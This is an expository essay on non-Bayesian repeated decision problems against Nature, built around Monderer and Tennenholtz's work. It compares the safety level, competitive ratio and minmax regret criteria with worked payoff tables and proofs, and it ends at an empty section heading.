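# Learning in Repeated Games Against Nature Without a Prior

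## The repeated game against Nature and the agent without a prior

A repeated game against Nature models an agent that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision without knowing what circumstances it will meet. At each stage the agent picks an action, and its reward depends on that action and the state of the environment. "Nature" is the traditional name for whatever selects the state. It may be the weather, a stock market or another person, and it need not be hostile, rational or random. Statisticians, game theorists and computer scientists have worked on such problems since the 1950s, often under other names. In *Strategies for prediction under imperfect monitoring*, Lugosi, Mannor and Stoltz list regret minimization, on-line learning and the prediction of individual sequences among these names.

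*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Decision Making* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 1997) studies a version of the game with especially few assumptions. The agent does not know the payoffs of its actions or how Nature chooses states, and it assigns no probabilities to either.

### A single stage

The building block is a one-off decision problem with three ingredients: a finite set A of actions, a finite set S of states, and a payoff function u that gives the agent's reward u(a, s) for action a in state s. Monderer and Tennenholtz require every payoff to be positive, because one of their standards of success divides one payoff by another. The whole problem fits in a table with a row for each action and a column for each state. Here is a small one, with actions a, b and c and states s₁ and s₂:

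| Action | State s₁ | State s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 6 |
| b | 50 | 5 |
| c | 100 | 1 |

Action a gives the same payoff in both states. Action c gives a very large payoff in s₁ and almost nothing in s₂, and b falls between them. An agent that knew the payoff table and could see the state before acting would play c in s₁ and a in s₂. The agent in the model doesn't know the table and can't see the state before acting. It knows that it has three actions and that there are two states (an upper bound on the number of states would also be enough), and it has to learn the six payoffs by playing.

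### Stages, histories and policies

The agent now faces this same table at infinitely many stages, t = 1, 2, 3, and so on. At stage t, Nature chooses a state $s_t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ without seeing $s_t$, and the agent receives $u(a_t, s_t)$. Monderer and Tennenholtz remark that no useful analysis would be possible if the actions, states and payoffs could also change in a completely arbitrary way.

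A history is the record of everything the agent has seen up to some point. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every possible history. Formally, it is a function $F: H \to \Delta(A)$, where H is the set of possible histories and $\Delta(A)$ is the set of probability distributions over the actions. A deterministic policy assigns a single action to each history, as in "play c until it gives a reward below 10, then play a forever". A randomised policy can use chance to choose an action, as in "with probability 0.1 play an action at random, and otherwise play whichever action has the highest average reward so far".

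Formally, a policy specifies an action after every possible history of play. The example has six action-state pairs, so ten stages can unfold in $6^{10}$ ways, or about 60 million. In practice, people write policies as short rules. The broad formal definition is useful for negative results, because a proof that no policy can do something rules out every procedure the agent could base on what it has seen.

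### What the agent does not know, and what it gets to see

The agent has two kinds of uncertainty. Payoff uncertainty is ignorance of the payoff table, and strategic uncertainty is ignorance of how Nature picks states, including whether the agent's own choices influence it. Monderer and Tennenholtz illustrate the difference with two investors. The first invests in a stock-market index every day. The state is the day's percentage change in the index. This investor can calculate the profit from any trade given any change, but doesn't know how the index will change tomorrow, and so has only strategic uncertainty. The second investor buys units of a mutual fund whose managers do not disclose their strategy. The state is now the list of percentage changes in individual stocks. Even if this investor knew that every stock would rise by one percent tomorrow, they could not say what a unit of the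 fund would earn, so they have both kinds of uncertainty. Game theorists call the first situation a game with complete information and the second a game with incomplete information.

After each stage, an agent with perfect monitoring sees both its reward and the state that obtained, while an agent with imperfect monitoring sees only its reward. Both investors have perfect monitoring because the day's price changes become public. Monderer and Tennenholtz illustrate imperfect monitoring with Bob, a newly married man who must decide each evening whether to have tea or coffee ready when his wife comes home. Her preference depends on her state that day, which Bob cannot predict when he chooses, and he has not been married long enough to know how she reacts to either drink in any given mood. He has perfect monitoring if he can see that she has come home happy, sad or nervous and also hears what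 she says about the drink. He has imperfect monitoring if all he gets is "thanks" or "that's terrible".

The table above shows how much the difference matters. Suppose the agent plays b, c, c, b while the states run s₁, s₁, s₂, s₂. Its rewards are 50, 100, 1 and 5. With perfect monitoring, it can now fill in the rows for b and c, leaving only row a blank. With imperfect monitoring, it knows that b has yielded 50 and 5 and that c has yielded 100 and 1, but it cannot tell which of these rewards belong to the same column. A table in which b yields 5 in s₁ and 50 in s₂ fits its experience equally well. In that table b is the best reply to s₂, but in the true table b yields only 5 in s₂ and a is better.

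An agent that already knew the table could often infer the state from its reward without seeing it. For example, a reward of 50 from b could only have come from s₁, although a reward of 6 from a would give the agent no information about the state. Subert (1967), in *Repetitive Play of an Unknown Game Against Nature*, had earlier classified work on these problems similarly, by what the player knows about the game at the outset and what data arrive during play. The distinction matters when reading the literature because a theorem for a known game with unseen states and a theorem for an unknown game with visible states are about quite different agents.

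Some later work uses "imperfect monitoring" more broadly. In the model Lugosi and colleagues study, the agent receives a signal that depends on the outcome and perhaps on its action, and the signal may not reveal even the reward. Their motivating example is a wireless transmitter that does not find out promptly how much of its message reached the base station. From here on, the term has its narrower 1997 sense, in which the agent always sees its reward.

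### Fixed-sequence and reactive Nature

Monderer and Tennenholtz define Nature's strategy as a function G from the full history of actions and states to probabilities over the next state, and they let G depend on the payoff function. The model therefore covers a Nature that knows the payoffs and uses them against the agent, as well as any less hostile Nature. The agent and Nature choose independently within each stage, so Nature cannot observe the current action before choosing the state. This gives a deterministic policy little protection, because anyone who knows the policy and the history can compute the next action.

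The simplest strategies ignore the agent's actions. A fixed-sequence Nature chooses all its states in advance. A small investor in a large index faces something close to this, because the investor's trades are too small to move prices. Subert defines Nature this way, as a passive player that picks its whole sequence before play begins. A reactive Nature's next state may depend on the agent's past actions. A fund large enough to move the market faces a reactive Nature, and so does Bob if his wife stops wanting coffee after having it two evenings in a row.

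Monderer and Tennenholtz (1997) call a fixed sequence a "stationary" strategy, meaning only that Nature's choices do not depend on the history. In probability theory, a stationary process is one whose statistics stay the same over time, but a fixed sequence need not have this regularity. A million stages of s₁ followed by s₂ forever is stationary in their sense, and so is a sequence with no pattern.

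A policy that meets the same paper's standard of success against every fixed sequence may still fail it against some strategies of Nature, although the paper briefly argues otherwise. Suppose Bob tosses a single coin on the day of the wedding and serves the same drink every evening after that. Against any fixed sequence of wishes, his chance of serving the right drink on any evening is one half. But if his wife wants each evening whatever he did not serve the evening before, Bob is wrong every time after the first evening. Had he tossed a new coin each evening, his chance would have stayed at one half however her wishes depended on the past, because the past gives no information about that evening's toss. The policy that Monderer and Tennenholtz construct does toss a new coin at every stage, so the paper's argument holds for that policy.

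### What it means to have no prior

Fix a payoff function u, a policy F for the agent and a strategy G for Nature. The probability of any particular run of T stages is then

$$\Pr(a_1,s_1,\dots,a_T,s_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} F(h_{t-1})(a_t)\; G(q_{t-1})(s_t),$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is what the agent has seen before stage t and $q_{t-1}$ is the full record of actions and states. (Under imperfect monitoring the payoff function enters through $h_{t-1}$, which then holds actions and rewards but no states.) All the chance in this formula comes from the agent's own coins and from Nature's, if Nature tosses any.

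A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the payoff functions and strategies of Nature that it considers possible. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes rewards and states, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected reward averaged over all those possibilities. For example, a Bayesian Bob might begin 70 percent confident that his wife mostly prefers tea and assume that her moods on different days are independent. A non-Bayesian Bob assigns no such probabilities. The second investor is also non-Bayesian, provided the investor does not try to model the fund or the market probabilistically.

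A non-Bayesian agent has no prior over which to average its performance, so any guarantee of how well it will do, by whatever standard, must hold for each payoff function and each strategy of Nature. This is demanding because the agent's designer cannot dismiss a difficult environment as improbable.

An agent without a prior may still randomise its actions, and the results that follow often depend on its doing so. It may also know a lot about the game, as long as it assigns no probabilities to what it does not know. Monderer and Tennenholtz allow their agent to assume upper and lower bounds on its rewards. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Strategies in Repeated Games, Part I*, Shimkin and Shwartz (1994) give the player a finite list of possible games and tell it how rewards behave in each, but not which game it is playing. The opponent knows which game it is and plays to hurt the player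 as much as possible. Shimkin and Shwartz still call the player non-Bayesian because it puts no prior on the list.

### Why there is no transition function

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, usually models the environment as a Markov decision process, in which a transition function gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action. The example has two states and three actions, so it would need six probability distributions. Monderer and Tennenholtz do not define a transition function, and they explain in a footnote that every transition is possible in their setting. A list of permitted transitions would therefore exclude nothing, and the agent has no probabilities to attach to them.

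Restoring structure to the repeated game recovers familiar models. A Markov decision process is a repeated game in which the agent knows the payoff function and Nature's strategy, and the probabilities in that strategy depend only on the last state and action. If the agent has to learn those probabilities, some strategic uncertainty returns. The timing differs slightly, because the agent in a Markov decision process normally sees the current state before it acts, and in the repeated game it never does. Partially observable versions, where the agent gets only incomplete information about the state, require a level of monitoring somewhere between the two defined above.

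Bandit problems take their name from slot machines. At each stage the agent pulls one of several arms and sees only what that arm pays. The machine's condition corresponds to Nature's state, and the classical problem assumes that it follows a probabilistic law whose parameters the agent does not know. The repeated game assumes no such law, and Monderer and Tennenholtz suggest picturing a machine whose random seed somebody changes by hand between pulls.

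A good policy for the general game is not necessarily good for all of these special cases. Monderer and Tennenholtz say that their own policy does poorly on Markov decision processes and bandits compared with methods that exploit the structure of those problems. An agent that prepares for every possible sequence of states gives up any gain from knowing that most of them will not occur.

### Where the model came from

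The work began with Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND memorandum that became a book chapter in 1954. It compared criteria for one-off decisions against Nature by asking which axioms each satisfies. Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956) and a 1957 paper by James Hannan introduced repeated play. Blackwell studied what a player can force its average payoff to approach over many rounds. Hannan's player, as Gilliland and Ramamoorthi describe it in *A Conversation with James Hannan* (2010), makes a smoothed best reply to the record of its opponent's past moves. They add that few people knew the details until computer scientists rediscovered the work in the 1990s, partly because Hannan's writing was cryptic. Blackwell and Hannan both assumed that the player knows the game and sees Nature's past choices. Subert dropped both assumptions in 1967. Baños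 did the same in 1968, against an opponent that knows the whole game and sees the player's past moves, and Megiddo (1980) put the phrase "non-Bayesian" into the title of *On Repeated Games with Incomplete Information Played by Non-Bayesian Players*. Most of these authors after Milnor studied the player's long-run average payoff. Monderer and Tennenholtz also assumed an ignorant player, but they wanted it to reach satisfactory results quickly and get them at almost every stage.

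## Choosing what the agent should be guaranteed

An agent that aims for satisfactory results at almost every stage needs a definition of "satisfactory". Decision theorists have proposed several for the one-off problem in which the agent knows the payoff table but not the state. On the table with actions a, b and c, three of these definitions each lead to a different action.

### Four one-stage criteria

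The safety level, or maxmin value, is the largest payoff that a single action guarantees in every state:

$$v=\max_{a\in A}\,\min_{s\in S}\,u(a,s).$$

The worst payoffs of a, b and c are 6, 5 and 1. The safety level is therefore 6, and an agent using this criterion plays a.

An agent that randomises, and judges the result by its expected payoff, can sometimes guarantee more. Its best guarantee is the mixed safety level,

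$$v_{\text{mix}}=\max_{p\in\Delta(A)}\,\min_{s\in S}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\bigl[u(a,s)\bigr],$$

where the expectation is over an action a drawn with the probabilities p. Randomising gains nothing in the running example, because no action pays more than 6 in s₂. It does help Bob. Suppose that serving the drink his wife wants is worth 10 to him and serving the other one is worth 1. Tea alone guarantees him only 1, and so does coffee, but a fair coin gives him an expected payoff of 5.5 whichever drink she wants.

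The other two criteria compare the agent's payoff with M(s), the best payoff available in the state that obtains. The competitive ratio (CR) uses the quotient and minmax regret (MR) uses the difference:

$$CR=\min_{a}\max_{s}\frac{M(s)}{u(a,s)},\qquad MR=\min_{a}\max_{s}\,\bigl[M(s)-u(a,s)\bigr].$$

Tennenholtz's *Rational Competitive Analysis* gives the example of a trader who must change $100 into pounds at some point in the day while the exchange rate moves unpredictably. If the trader's strategy has a worst ratio of 2, the trader gets at least half the pounds that perfect foresight would have brought. If it has a worst regret of 20, the trader gets at most 20 pounds less than with perfect foresight. Regret over many stages instead compares the agent's total reward with that of the best single action in hindsight. To distinguish the two, "loss" will mean the one-stage difference M(s) −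 u(a, s).

In the running example the best payoffs are 100 in s₁ and 6 in s₂, which gives these figures:

| Action | Worst payoff | Worst ratio | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | **6** | 16.7 | 94 |
| b | 5 | **2** | 50 |
| c | 1 | 6 | **5** |

The agent chooses b under the competitive ratio and c under minmax regret. Switching from b to c gains 50 in s₁ and loses 4 in s₂. That is a good trade in absolute terms, but the loss is four fifths of b's payoff in s₂.

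### Carrying a criterion into the long run

An agent that starts without the payoff table cannot work out any of these actions at the first stage, but it can still aim to do about as well over time as it would have done knowing the table.

One way to make this precise is to turn the criterion into a target for each state and count the stages that reach it. Takahara, Nakano and Kijima (1978), in *Characterization of the Satisfactory Decision Principle*, connected one-stage criteria with Herbert Simon's idea that people look for an option that is good enough. They showed that the safety level corresponds to a constant target, and minmax regret to a target equal to the best payoff in the state minus a constant. The competitive ratio fits the same pattern, with M(s)/CR as the target. The running example has these targets:

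| Criterion | Target in s₁ | Met in s₁ by | Target in s₂ | Met in s₂ by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety level | 6 | a, b, c | 6 | a |
| Competitive ratio | 50 | b, c | 3 | a, b |
| Minmax regret | 95 | c | 1 | a, b, c |

For each criterion, only one action meets the target in both states, but an agent can also meet it at a particular stage with another action. For example, when the state is s₁, playing c meets the competitive-ratio target, just as playing b does.

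The other way is to bring the average payoff over time close to a benchmark. Monderer and Tennenholtz say that most earlier work on non-Bayesian repeated games used the mixed safety level. The average payoff of the best fixed action in hindsight is a stricter benchmark, since it is never below the mixed safety level.

These two approaches can lead to very different choices. Suppose the states alternate between s₁ and s₂. An agent that always plays c averages 50.5, far above the mixed safety level of 6, but its payoff is 1 at every second stage, so it misses the safety level half the time. An agent that always plays a averages 6 and never misses the safety level. Averaging makes sense when high payoffs can make up for low ones, as with money. Otherwise, counting stages makes more sense, although a count treats a stage that falls just short of the target the same as one that falls disastrously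 short.

### Delta-optimality

Monderer and Tennenholtz count stages. Call a stage good if M(s_t)/u(a_t, s_t) ≤ CR, and let $N_T$ be the number of good stages among the first T. For a number δ > 0, a policy F is δ-optimal if there is an integer K such that, for every payoff function u and every strategy G of Nature,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{F,G,u}\bigl(N_T\ge(1-\delta)\,T\ \text{ for every } T\ge K\bigr)\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

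A policy is optimal if it is δ-optimal for every δ > 0. For example, with δ = 0.1 and K = 5,000, there is at least a 90 percent chance that the share of good stages stays at or above 90 percent from stage 5,000 on.

The order of the conditions matters. The policy comes first, so the same policy must work for all payoff functions and all strategies of Nature, as any guarantee without a prior requires. K comes next and must also be the same for all of them. If K could depend on Nature's strategy, the agent would know that it would eventually do well but not when, and Nature could delay that point by withholding a difficult state. K may still depend on δ and on the numbers of actions and states. A smaller K means the guarantee takes effect sooner.

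The probability is over the agent's own coin tosses and any that Nature makes. The condition "for every T ≥ K" is inside the probability, so the same run of play must pass the test at every time from K on. A weaker definition would require a 90 percent chance of passing at each T separately. Every run could then fail at some time, as long as different runs failed at different times.

δ is both the tolerated share of bad stages and the tolerated chance that the whole run goes wrong. Monderer and Tennenholtz compare this with PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a standard machine learning model in which a learner must be nearly right with high probability after a reasonable amount of data.

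Their long-run definition for the safety level is similar but doesn't involve probabilities. A deterministic policy is safety-level optimal if, for every δ > 0, there is a K such that, for every T ≥ K, at least (1 − δ)T of the first T payoffs reach v. Again, the same K must work for all payoff functions and all sequences of states.

### When every policy passes

Bob's problem exposes a weakness in these definitions. His payoffs are (10, 1) for tea and (1, 10) for coffee. Each drink has a worst ratio of 10, so CR = 10, and no evening can ever have a ratio above 10. If Bob serves tea for the rest of his life to a wife who wants coffee every evening, all his evenings count as good. On this payoff table every policy is optimal. (A δ-optimal policy still has to do well on other tables, so the definition as a whole keeps some content.)

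The same thing happens whenever all actions have the same worst ratio. The safety level has the corresponding problem when all actions have the same worst payoff, and here both of Bob's drinks have a worst payoff of 1. Minmax regret also fails to separate them, since both have a worst loss of 9. Such ties are common. They arise whenever the agent has to match an unpredictable state, with equal rewards for each match and equal penalties for each miss.

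Requiring Bob to average at least 5.5, his mixed safety level, rules out serving tea every evening to a coffee drinker, which averages only 1. But 5.5 would be useless as a target for each evening, because if his wife's wishes followed a fair coin, any policy would yield 10 on about half the evenings and 1 on the rest.

A criterion can also be too easy to meet in some states. If the state is s₁ at every stage of the running example, b meets the competitive-ratio target every time but earns half of what c would earn.

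### What the payoffs have to mean

Bob can rank "exactly what I wanted" above "thanks", and "thanks" above "that's terrible", without being able to say how much better each answer is. Such a ranking is enough to find the safety level, because finding the worst payoff of each action and then the best of these involves only comparisons. Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008) note in *Characterizing cautious choice* that any change of scale that preserves the order of the payoffs leaves the maxmin actions unchanged. Monderer and Tennenholtz call their approach qualitative for this reason, and contrast it with the work on average payoffs.

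Averages and losses are meaningful only if differences between payoffs are, and ratios also require a meaningful zero. Adding 100 to every payoff in the running example leaves the worst losses unchanged, but it changes the worst ratios of a, b and c to 1.89, 1.33 and 1.05, so the competitive-ratio agent switches from b to c. Taking logarithms of the original payoffs turns their ratios into differences, so an agent that minimises its worst loss on the logarithmic scale plays b.

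Monderer and Tennenholtz also sketch a version of the competitive ratio that needs no arithmetic. The agent has a level of regret for each pair of outcomes, the one it got and the one it could have had, and it only has to rank these levels. Bob would have to judge, for example, whether hearing "thanks" when he could have heard "exactly what I wanted" is worse than hearing "that's terrible" when he could have heard "thanks". This requires more than ranking the three answers, but he still doesn't need numbers.

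Brafman and Tennenholtz (2000), in *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, considered an observer who knows which actions an agent prefers for each set of states it considers possible, but not what values it puts on outcomes. They proved that if maxmin explains these preferences with some table of values, then minmax regret and the competitive ratio can each explain them with another table. In the running example, the observer could score the payoffs 1, 5, 6, 50 and 100 as −1000, −10, 0, 1 and 2. The order is the same, but the worst losses of a, b and c are now 2, 10 and 1000, so minmax regret leads to the cautious action a. The three criteria still differ for an agent that receives its rewards in pounds, because it can't choose the scores.

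### Milnor's axioms

Milnor compared the safety level and minmax regret with two other criteria. Laplace's criterion treats all states as equally likely and picks the action with the highest average payoff. Hurwicz's criterion picks the action with the highest weighted average of its best and worst payoffs, with a fixed weight α on the best. In the running example, it picks c whenever α is above about 0.07.

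All four criteria satisfy some basic axioms. The labels and order of rows and columns make no difference, for instance, and the agent never chooses an action that pays less than another in every state. The axioms that separate the criteria are more interesting:

- Linearity: adding the same constant to every payoff, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, does not change the choice.
- Column linearity: adding a constant to every payoff in one column does not change the choice.
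- Row adjunction: a new action does not change the ranking of the old ones.
- Column duplication: adding a copy of an existing column does not change the choice.
- Convexity: if two actions are both optimal, an action that pays the average of the two in every state is optimal too.

Milnor did not examine the competitive ratio, so its column below follows from the definition. The Hurwicz column assumes a positive weight on the best payoff.

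| Axiom | Safety level | Minmax regret | Competitive ratio | Laplace | Hurwicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Column linearity | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Row adjunction | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Column duplication | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Convexity | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Column linearity is the best argument against the safety level. Suppose the agent receives a bonus of 10 whenever s₂ occurs, whatever it does. The bonus gives no reason to change actions, but the worst payoffs of a, b and c become 6, 15 and 11, so the safety-level agent switches from a to b. The competitive-ratio agent switches from b to c. The minmax-regret agent stays with c, because the best payoff in s₂ and the agent's own payoff there both rise by 10, which leaves its regret unchanged.

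Row adjunction counts against minmax regret and the competitive ratio. Suppose the agent gets a fourth action d that pays 1 in s₁ and 90 in s₂. Minmax regret now selects b instead of c, and the competitive ratio selects a instead of b, though neither selects d. It is odd to switch between two options because of a third that will be rejected. A defender of regret can reply that d raises the best available payoff in s₂, which matters if the aim is to stay close to that payoff.

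An agent might want to satisfy both axioms. However, Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates a theorem of Milnor's that only Laplace's criterion satisfies column linearity together with a consistent ranking of actions, symmetry between states and the ban on dominated actions. Laplace's criterion amounts to a uniform prior, which a non-Bayesian agent has declined to adopt.

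Duplicating a column can reverse the choice made under Laplace's criterion. Gustafsson (2023), in *Decisions under Ignorance*, considers two options that pay (8, 2) and (1, 7). Their averages are 5 and 4. If the agent splits the second state into two that differ in some irrelevant detail, the payoffs become (8, 2, 2) and (1, 7, 7), the averages become 4 and 5, and the choice reverses. An agent with no probabilities has no grounds for preferring one way of dividing up the states over another.

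Indifference to duplicates also has a drawback. Brafman and Tennenholtz imagine Alex, who likes only Swiss chocolate and finds an unmarked bar. He would eat it if he knew it came from either Switzerland or France, and the same holds with any other country in place of France. Under all three of their criteria, he must then also eat it when it could come from any of six countries. The number of countries that would disappoint him makes no difference, which is hard to accept if he has even a rough idea of how common Swiss bars are.

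If an ignorant agent's ranking of actions does not depend on which other actions are available, it can take into account only each action's best and worst payoffs. This is a theorem of Hurwicz's, which the essay *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) presents in simplified form. For example, one action might pay (1, 1, 10) across three states and another (10, 10, 1). Each pays the same in the first two states, so the agent may merge those states, which leaves (1, 10) against (10, 1). If only the payoffs matter and not the states they fall in, the agent must be indifferent. By the same principle, (10, 10, 1) is as good as (1, 10, 10). So (1, 1, 10) is as good as (1, 10, 10), even though the second is never worse and is much better in one state. The theorem does not apply to minmax regret or the competitive ratio, because their rankings do depend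 on the other actions available.

Maskin also found it a bit odd to use axioms about lotteries to defend a theory without probabilities, so he characterised maxmin from rankings alone. This version replaces convexity with the requirement that an action be optimal if its outcome in every state lies between those of two optimal actions. Maxmin is the only rule that satisfies this requirement and the other axioms, assuming there is a third outcome between any two unequal outcomes.

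The violation of row adjunction has a practical consequence for an agent that is still learning its payoffs. The agent needs only the rewards it gets from playing b to find b's worst payoff, but to find b's worst ratio it also needs to know the payoffs of other actions in the same states, including actions such as d that it may never want to play again.

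## What can be secured at almost every stage when only rewards are seen

An agent that sees only its rewards can secure the safety level at almost every stage, but not the competitive ratio.

### A rule that secures the safety level

Monderer and Tennenholtz give a short rule for the safety level. The agent plays each action once. After that, it always plays the action whose lowest reward so far is highest, breaking ties in any way.

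With $n_A$ actions, an agent that follows this rule gets less than the safety level v at most $n_A-1$ times, however long it plays. Some action $a^*$ has worst payoff v, so its lowest reward so far is never below v. If another action ever pays less than v, its lowest reward stays below that of $a^*$, and the agent never plays it again after the opening round of trials. Each action other than $a^*$ can therefore pay less than v only once.

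The proof doesn't depend on how Nature picks states. The bound would hold even if Nature saw each action before choosing the state, so it doesn't matter here that a deterministic agent is predictable, though this is often a weakness. The agent only has to rank its rewards, and doesn't need to know v or the number of states. By stage T the share of bad stages is at most $(n_A-1)/T$, so $K=(n_A-1)/\delta$ meets the definition of safety-level optimality. With three actions and δ = 0.01, K is 200 stages.

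No deterministic policy can guarantee fewer bad stages. Suppose there is only one state, and every action gives a reward of 1 except for one that gives 2. The safety level is then 2, but the action that gives 2 may be the last one the agent tries.

In the running example, where a pays 6 in both states, b pays 50 or 5 and c pays 100 or 1, a run might go like this:

| Stage | State | Action | Reward | Lowest so far (a, b, c) |
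|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₁ | a | 6 | 6, –, – |
| 2 | s₁ | b | 50 | 6, 50, – |
| 3 | s₁ | c | 100 | 6, 50, 100 |
| 4 | s₁ | c | 100 | 6, 50, 100 |
| 5 | s₂ | c | 1 | 6, 50, 1 |
| 6 | s₁ | b | 50 | 6, 50, 1 |
| 7 | s₂ | b | 5 | 6, 5, 1 |
| 8 onwards | either | a | 6 | 6, 5, 1 |

The agent plays c until s₂ first occurs, then b until s₂ occurs again, then a forever. Its reward falls below 6 at two stages, the most the bound allows, and Nature can delay these stages for any length of time.

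### What the safety level costs

Suppose that s₂ occurs once in every 1,000 stages. Action c would then average about 99.9 per stage and b just under 50, but the agent ends up with a, which yields 6. Compared with c, it gives up 94 at each of 999 stages to gain 5 at the remaining one. Its reward also falls as it gains experience, from 100 to 50 and then to 6.

This is a terrible choice if payoffs are money, but a sensible one if any payoff below 6 means that an irreplaceable machine breaks. Reinforcement learning researchers have faced the same choice. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, presented a learning algorithm for Markov decision processes that minimises the largest total cost the agent could incur, with later costs discounted. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* calls this worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive".

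In *Exploration vs Exploitation vs Safety*, Galichet, Sebag and Teytaud (2014) studied the same rule, which they called MIN, for bandits whose rewards come from fixed probability distributions. They proved that its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of stages if the action with the highest worst reward also has the highest average reward. The running example violates that condition whenever s₂ is rare.

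Their main algorithm is less strict. It scores each action by the average of its lowest rewards, say the lowest 1 percent, minus a penalty that is larger for actions tried less often. If s₂ occurs at random once in 1,000 stages, then c's lowest 1 percent of rewards average about 90 in the long run, against 45.5 for b and 6 for a, so the agent should stay with c. But during the first hundred plays of c, its score is its lowest reward, and there is about a one in ten chance that s₂ occurs in that time. If it does, the agent abandons c and may never return. The score also reacts slowly. If Nature switched to s₂ for good after a million plays of c, the agent would receive a reward of 1 about 4,000 times before c's score fell below 50.

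If the designer knows what reward would be good enough, the agent can use it as a threshold. In *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024) add up the shortfall each time the agent plays an action whose average reward is below the threshold. Their algorithm picks a promising action, plays it repeatedly, and drops it when a cautious estimate of its average falls below the threshold. If some action's average exceeds the threshold, the expected total shortfall stays below a constant however long the agent plays. If s₂ were rare and random, only c would have an average above a threshold of 60. The guarantee requires each action to have a fixed average, which may not hold when Nature is arbitrary. The algorithm also needs many samples to judge an average, whereas a single reward below v proves that an action is not a safety-level action.

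### Two payoff tables that the agent cannot tell apart

For the competitive ratio, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that no policy works if the agent sees only its rewards. Their proof uses two payoff tables with two actions, here called top and bottom, and three states. The payoffs come from three positive numbers with x > 4y > 16z, such as 20, 4 and 0.9. The top row is the same in both tables, and the bottom row contains the same payoffs in a different order:

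| Row | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, in both tables | 2x = 40 | 2y = 8 | 2z = 1.8 |
| Bottom, in table I | x = 20 | y = 4 | z = 0.9 |
| Bottom, in table II | y = 4 | z = 0.9 | x = 20 |

In table I, top's reward is twice bottom's in every state, so the competitive ratio is 1 and every stage at which the agent plays bottom is bad. In table II, top's worst ratio is 20/1.8, or about 11.1, in s₃. Bottom's ratios are 40/4 = 10 in s₁, about 8.9 in s₂ and 1 in s₃. The competitive ratio is therefore 10, and bottom attains it. Playing bottom is always good in table II, and playing top is bad whenever the state is s₃. Top's worst ratio, x/2z, is larger than bottom's ratios in s₁ and s₂, 2x/y and 2y/z, exactly when x > 4y and y > 4z.

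Suppose Nature draws one of the three states at each stage, independently and with equal probabilities. Top then yields 40, 8 or 1.8 with equal probability, and bottom yields 20, 4 or 0.9 with equal probability. This is true in both tables and after every history, so a policy produces the same histories with the same probabilities in both tables, and therefore plays top equally often.

Let f be the share of stages at which the agent plays top. In the long run, the share of bad stages is 1 − f in table I and f/3 in table II. The larger of these is smallest when f = 3/4, where both equal 1/4, so no policy can be δ-optimal for any δ below 1/4. Monderer and Tennenholtz use a looser estimate, which rules out values below about 0.15. Randomising or using a longer memory does not lower the bound, which holds even if the agent knows Nature's probabilities and knows that the true table is one of these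 two. If the agent could see the state after playing bottom, it could identify the true table from a single such stage, and with perfect monitoring a policy that secures the competitive ratio does exist.

The running example has the same problem. If a fair coin decides between s₁ and s₂, the agent cannot tell the true table from one with b's two payoffs swapped. It should play b in the true table, but in the swapped table the worst ratios of a, b and c are 16.7, 20 and 50, so it should play a. Again, under every policy, at least a quarter of the stages are bad in one of the two tables.

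Minmax regret also fails, but showing this takes different numbers, because with the payoffs 20, 4 and 0.9, top has the smaller worst loss in both tables. The failure appears if top pays 8, 5 and 2, and bottom pays either 7, 4 and 1 or 4, 1 and 7. In the first case top never loses anything, so the agent should play it. In the second, top's worst loss is 5 and bottom's is 4, so the agent should play bottom.

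Reordering a row's payoffs does not change the lowest one, so it does not affect the safety level. In both tables, top's lowest payoff is 1.8 and bottom's is 0.9, so top is the safety-level action.

An agent that sees only its own payoffs can also secure a target for its average payoff. Kuminov and Tennenholtz (2008), in *As Safe As It Gets*, consider such an agent moving between several unknown games against an opponent. They assume that different moves by the opponent always give the agent different payoffs for the same action, and that the agent can always return to the start. Their algorithm brings the agent's average payoff close to the best expected average it could guarantee if it knew the games. It tries random actions at random times and counts how often each payoff appears. For example, if Nature chose s₁ half the time, half of bottom's rewards would be 20 in table I and 4 in table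 II, so the counts would show which table the agent faces. When payoffs appear about equally often, the algorithm cannot match them up, so it treats the opponent's moves behind them as a single move that gives their average payoff. This has little effect on the agent's overall average, because equally frequent moves contribute equally to it. The matching still matters for the competitive ratio, which is judged stage by stage.

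### The same problem in medical trials

A trial gives each patient only one treatment, so it can show how outcomes vary under each treatment but not how the same patient would have fared under both. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, describes the equivalent problem for a website that tests two versions of a page. Suppose half the users shown each version click. The new version may have changed nobody's behaviour, or it may have won over half the users and put off the other half. The share it put off could be anything from 0 to 50 percent, and more data of the same kind cannot narrow that range, although information about individual users can. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, derive similar bounds on how often a treatment harms patients directly and how often through side effects, and also use patients' characteristics to tighten them.

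Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, propose choosing the decision rule with the smallest worst-case loss across all possibilities consistent with the data. When they applied this to an invasive heart examination, the recommended rule varied substantially with the policy they compared it to and with how much worse they considered causing a death than failing to prevent one.

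An agent in the repeated game could reason in the same way. In the running example, it would assume that a earns 6 when c would earn 100, that b earns 5 when c would earn 100, and that c earns 1 when b would earn 50. The worst ratios for a, b and c are then 16.7, 20 and 50, so it would play a, the safety-level action. The rule for the safety level already guarantees such a ratio. At all but $n_A-1$ stages the reward is at least v, so the ratio is at most the largest payoff in the table divided by v. In this example the bound is 16.7, far worse than the ratio of 2 that an agent could achieve if it knew the table.

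### How to tell that a target is out of reach

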